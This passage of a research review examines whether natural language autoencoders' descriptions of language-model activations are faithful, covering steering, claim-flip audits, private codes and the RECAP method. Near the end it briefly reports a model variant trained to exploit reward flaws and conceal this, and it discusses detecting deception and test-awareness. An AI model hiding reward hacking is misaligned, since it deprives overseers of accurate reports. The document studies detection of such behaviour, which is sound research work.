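They also tested whether changing a description could change the model's behaviour. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 tends to complete the couplet with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference,

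Δ = ĥ_edited − ĥ_original,

to the model's real activation at the line break, after rescaling it. At sufficient strength "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked about half the time, and some of the completions were garbled.

This is good evidence that the edited words correspond to a direction the later layers respond to. It is weaker evidence about the rebuilt vectors, because the subtraction cancels any error they share, so the steering could succeed even if neither vector could replace the original activation. The researchers also tried the stricter test of replacing the activation with the vector rebuilt from the edited description, scaled to the original length. This had no effect in Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, using an NLA trained on the layer where earlier work had located the planning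 of the rhyme.

In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number while the system prompt rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description produced a steering vector that led to more odd answers than a random vector did. Since the edit doesn't contain the answer, it can't have worked just by promoting a word, as the "mouse" edit might have. But the model's behaviour on this prompt was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

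### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much the reconstruction depends on each specific claim. The score is a normalised cosine similarity,

r = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor),

where the floor is the average similarity between rebuilt vectors and activations they do not belong to. It is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. Dingeto replaces one claim with a false or different alternative, leaves the rest of the description alone, and calculates the score again. If the score falls by more than a threshold, such as 0.05, the claim counts as grounded.

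In an artificial setting, a small model reads stories built from a template, so the correct description is always known. In one story, Mia carries a compass in a forest. The NLA wrote that Mia was at a market with a mirror and would go on to paint and find a shell, and this description scored 0.94.

| Claim | True? | Score after the flip | Drop | Grounded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | Yes | 0.93 | 0.01 | No |
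| Market | No | 0.84 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Mirror | No | 0.83 | 0.11 | Yes |
| Paint | No | 0.80 | 0.14 | Yes |
| Shell | No | 0.94 | 0.00 | No |

The reconstruction depends on three of the false claims and barely on the one true claim. The claim with the largest effect, that Mia paints, can't be even a garbled description of the activation, because Dingeto took the activation before the model had processed the part of the story that mentions the activity.

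Dingeto then audited a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary web text. Its descriptions had an average score of 0.84, but only about 32 of their 1,517 specific claims (2.1%) were grounded at the threshold of 0.05. The share was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10. The score seems to depend mostly on the general topic. It was still 0.75 after paraphrasing, but fell to 0.32 after shuffling the words and to 0.04 after masking the content words.

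The figure of 2% is a lower bound, because the test is not very sensitive. In a control where the activation was known to encode a topic, a related test detected that topic only 28% of the time. If the flip test missed specific claims at the same rate, which no one has established, the real share would be about 7.5%. The result also depends on the quality of the edits. One judge model made valid edits only 68.4% of the time, and its oversized edits inflated the apparent share of grounded claims about sevenfold. Dingeto therefore used another model, whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time.

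The activation may also not have contained many of the missing details, at least in a form a linear probe can read. Linear probes recovered specific facts from single activations only about 6% of the time after correcting for chance, compared with about 18% for the general topic. The NLA's verbalizer filled in the missing details anyway, and the score did not penalise it for doing so.

### Private codes

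The false claims about the market and the mirror are examples of what Dingeto calls private codes, false wording that the reconstructor has learned to rely on. Because the verbalizer and reconstructor train together, they can develop conventions that only they use. Private codes appeared in all five ordinary training runs on the artificial stories.

Dingeto tested whether the codes were private by replacing the reconstructor with an independent one that had never seen the verbalizer's descriptions. For the kinds of claim that carried codes, the grounded share fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims stayed grounded. A less capable reconstructor would have done worse on true claims too, so the codes were probably specific to the original verbalizer and reconstructor.

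Dingeto attributes the ungrounded details in the released Qwen NLA to information missing from the activation, not to private codes. Denamganaï's results are mostly consistent with this. Denamganaï tested how well reconstructors can match descriptions to statements about a conversation. For Qwen2.5-7B, an independent reconstructor did no worse than the original. For Gemma-3-12B, the original did better when the statements were shown word for word, which suggests that this NLA uses some private conventions. An independent reconstructor therefore provides a useful check that FVE alone can't.

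### Training the model to be readable

Dingeto first tried two more obvious remedies. Training the model to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions destroyed information that even newly trained probes could not recover. Rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims raised the reward but not the share of grounded claims in the audit, because the verbalizer had only learned to structure its sentences differently.

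The remedy that worked changes the model under study. Dingeto's method, RECAP, adds small linear predictors during the model's training and minimises

L_language + w · L_predictors.

The weight w sets how strongly the model is pushed to make chosen facts easy for the predictors to read from an activation. In the artificial setting, independent probes could then read the chosen facts perfectly, and new verbalizers stated them correctly almost every time. No private codes appeared, and the language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001.

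The results were weaker in Pythia-160M, a small real language model, where the task was to name which of 64 chosen words had appeared recently. The words a verbalizer named were correct 44% of the time with RECAP and 6% without it. Probes did better than the verbalizer, ranking its true claims above its false ones with an AUROC of 0.965 with RECAP and 0.823 without it. Dingeto therefore recommends checking claims against a probe instead of trusting the text. When an adversary replaced true words with whichever false ones kept the reconstruction score highest, the probe's AUROC was still 0.95 with RECAP, while the probe for the ordinary model was at chance.

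RECAP has to be part of the model's training, and most of its benefit disappeared after 250 further training steps without the predictors. It also gave no advantage for words outside the chosen set. More importantly for faithfulness, it makes information decodable without making the model use it. Dingeto reports that patching the activations carrying the chosen content barely changed the model's behaviour.

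### Starting from false descriptions

Another experiment tested how much an NLA's claims depend on its warm start. Experimenters trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B. One learned from ordinary descriptions by Claude, and the other learned from descriptions that they had asked Claude to make false but related to the text. A judge model then checked both NLAs' claims against 1,000 new passages.

| | Ordinary start | False start |
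|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims judged true after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims judged true at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs rebuilt activations almost equally well, although one made about ten times as many true claims as the other. The share of true claims from the NLA with the ordinary start fell by almost two thirds while its FVE rose.

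Training did remove some falsehoods. When the experimenters added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start description, it disappeared within the first 100 of 780 training rounds. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. A false claim that varies with the input can remain, because it may help the reconstructor tell one activation from another.

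The false descriptions were partly correct, because Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage accurately even when asked to make everything up. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each description, which concerns the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67, so a few correct words about the end of the text may account for most of the score.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports a baseline in which a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B was trained on only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, so an NLA could get a respectable score largely by quoting the text.

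The experiment with false descriptions used one fairly small model and 20,000 documents, and the share of true claims is much higher in Anthropic's larger NLAs. With the NLA for Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about themes and 24% of claims about details were true. But that NLA had an FVE of only 0.61, so a higher FVE does not reliably indicate more accurate descriptions across NLAs for different models.

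### Identifying a state without explaining it

Even a description with no false claims about the text might not explain anything. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, distinguish identifying a state from characterising what it does. They imagine a description with two parts. The first lists apologetic words, such as "sorry", that the state responds to, and the second claims that the model has chosen to break bad news gently. The first part may be all the reconstructor needs to find the right region of the activation space. The second part is the explanation, but deleting it might leave the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new words moved the rebuilt vector.

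The reconstruction score depends on the activation, the description and the reconstructor, but not on the model's later layers. If someone replaced those layers with others that used the activation for a different purpose, every existing description would keep its score, even though any claim about what the activation does could now be false. An interchange intervention would detect the change.

Šekrst and Geld also argue that the deletion experiment does not answer their objection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted only claims about the input text, which help to identify the state, and they say that the results do not extend to claims about the model's thinking. Related false claims mattered more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness rather than truth.

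Editing "rabbit" or "rewarded" did change the model's behaviour, and Šekrst and Geld accept that words can move the rebuilt vector in ways that matter. But they point out that the evidence about the state's role came from steering the model and observing its output, not from the reconstruction score. The reward experiment also does not show what the state is. It might be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency to give a certain kind of answer, and steering could have the same effect in each case.

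Their criticism of the score is convincing, but they go slightly too far in calling the score completely insensitive to explanations. If a model represents its plan to soften bad news separately from the apologetic words, a description that mentions the plan should help rebuild the activation. But the score can't distinguish a plan that later layers use from one that they don't.

Denamganaï tested a similar distinction by asking whether NLA descriptions help a reader choose between statements about a conversation. A score of 0% means the description was no more useful than one from an unrelated conversation, and 100% means a perfect ranking. For Qwen2.5-7B, readers scored 58% to 74% at recognising which conversation an activation came from. A language model that read the descriptions scored only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B at telling a true statement from similar false ones.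 It scored 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself.

A harder test concerned the model's own processing. Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, then ran them again without the hint to determine whether it had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and readers could infer little from them about its effect.

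### The case for using NLAs anyway

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes and using them to form hypotheses that other methods can test, rather than treating a high FVE as proof that a description is true. In one case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led the researchers to look for faulty training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

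They also tested NLAs on a version of Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit known flaws in its reward system and to hide that it was doing so. An automated investigator with access to an NLA could discover the underlying motive without seeing the training data, while one with an SAE did not reliably benefit. Descriptions can be useful for this kind of search even when many of their details are wrong, because a false lead wastes only the time needed to check it.

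Šekrst and Geld reply that independent checks are hardest to find where people most want to use NLAs, such as to detect deception or to find out whether a model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied how realistic the prompts were and steered the model towards or away from this suspicion, and the NLA's measurements generally moved as expected. Šekrst and Geld object that a state that only tracks how artificial a prompt looks could produce the same results. The experiments suggest that the NLA detects something real, but they don't settle whether it is suspicion of being tested.

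Bazzani and Mossing (Mossing also worked on the original NLA paper) offer further evidence that the descriptions contain real information. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of 32 versions of the question, the model guessed better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. Invented details could not easily produce this result, which shows that the NLA makes some information easier to read, but not that the model would have used that information in its ordinary processing.

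For the last 50 rounds of training, the researchers also used a judge model to reward claims that matched the text and penalise those that did not. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. But when they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judge could check only claims about the text and its likely continuations, so the reward does not directly discourage false claims about the model's reasoning.

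Their results also support one of the critics' main points. Scores on all their tests improved during the first 100 rounds, but the explanations later became worse at revealing a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer, while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace information useful to an investigator with information more useful for rebuilding the vector.

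### Putting the rebuilt vector back into the model

A splicing test like those for SAEs would show directly whether the later layers treat ĥ like h. No published study appears to report one for unedited text descriptions. The closest result is the patching experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, which used edited descriptions and looked only at the rhyme.

Furuichi and Phan (2026), in *Pixel Auto-Encoder*, ran such a test with images instead of text. They converted activations from LFM3-1.7B, a 24-layer language model, into 32-by-32-pixel images, rebuilt the activations from the images, and let the model continue. The KL divergence was 0.118 when the images could look like anything. It rose to 0.392 when the researchers also trained the images to resemble pictures of relevant concepts, so the more readable images were less useful to the later layers.

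Among the images that most resembled their target pictures, changing 1% of the pixels at random raised the KL divergence from 0.653 to 1.385 but lowered the similarity to the target picture only from 0.898 to 0.880. A person would see almost the same picture, but the later layers received a substantially different state. Text might have the same problem, and a splicing test with small changes to the wording could detect it.

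For text, a low KL divergence would show that the description contains most of what the later layers need to make their predictions. It would not show that the description is true, because a private code could pass the test too. To rule out private codes, a researcher could give the description to the original model, which has had no opportunity to learn a code shared with the verbalizer, and compare the resulting state with h. No published study appears to have done this with full NLA descriptions either.

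The comparison would not be straightforward, because a model reading about a plan to rhyme with "rabbit" is in a different state from a model about to write the rhyme. It would probably require a learned conversion between the two states, which would have to be simple enough not to become a reconstructor itself. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) takes a step toward this comparison by using the frozen model and a calibrated reader to derive a direction from the text of a candidate concept, then comparing that direction with the original activation. The method ranks individual concepts of a few tokens each, so it does not test the longer claims about reasoning that make NLA descriptions attractive.
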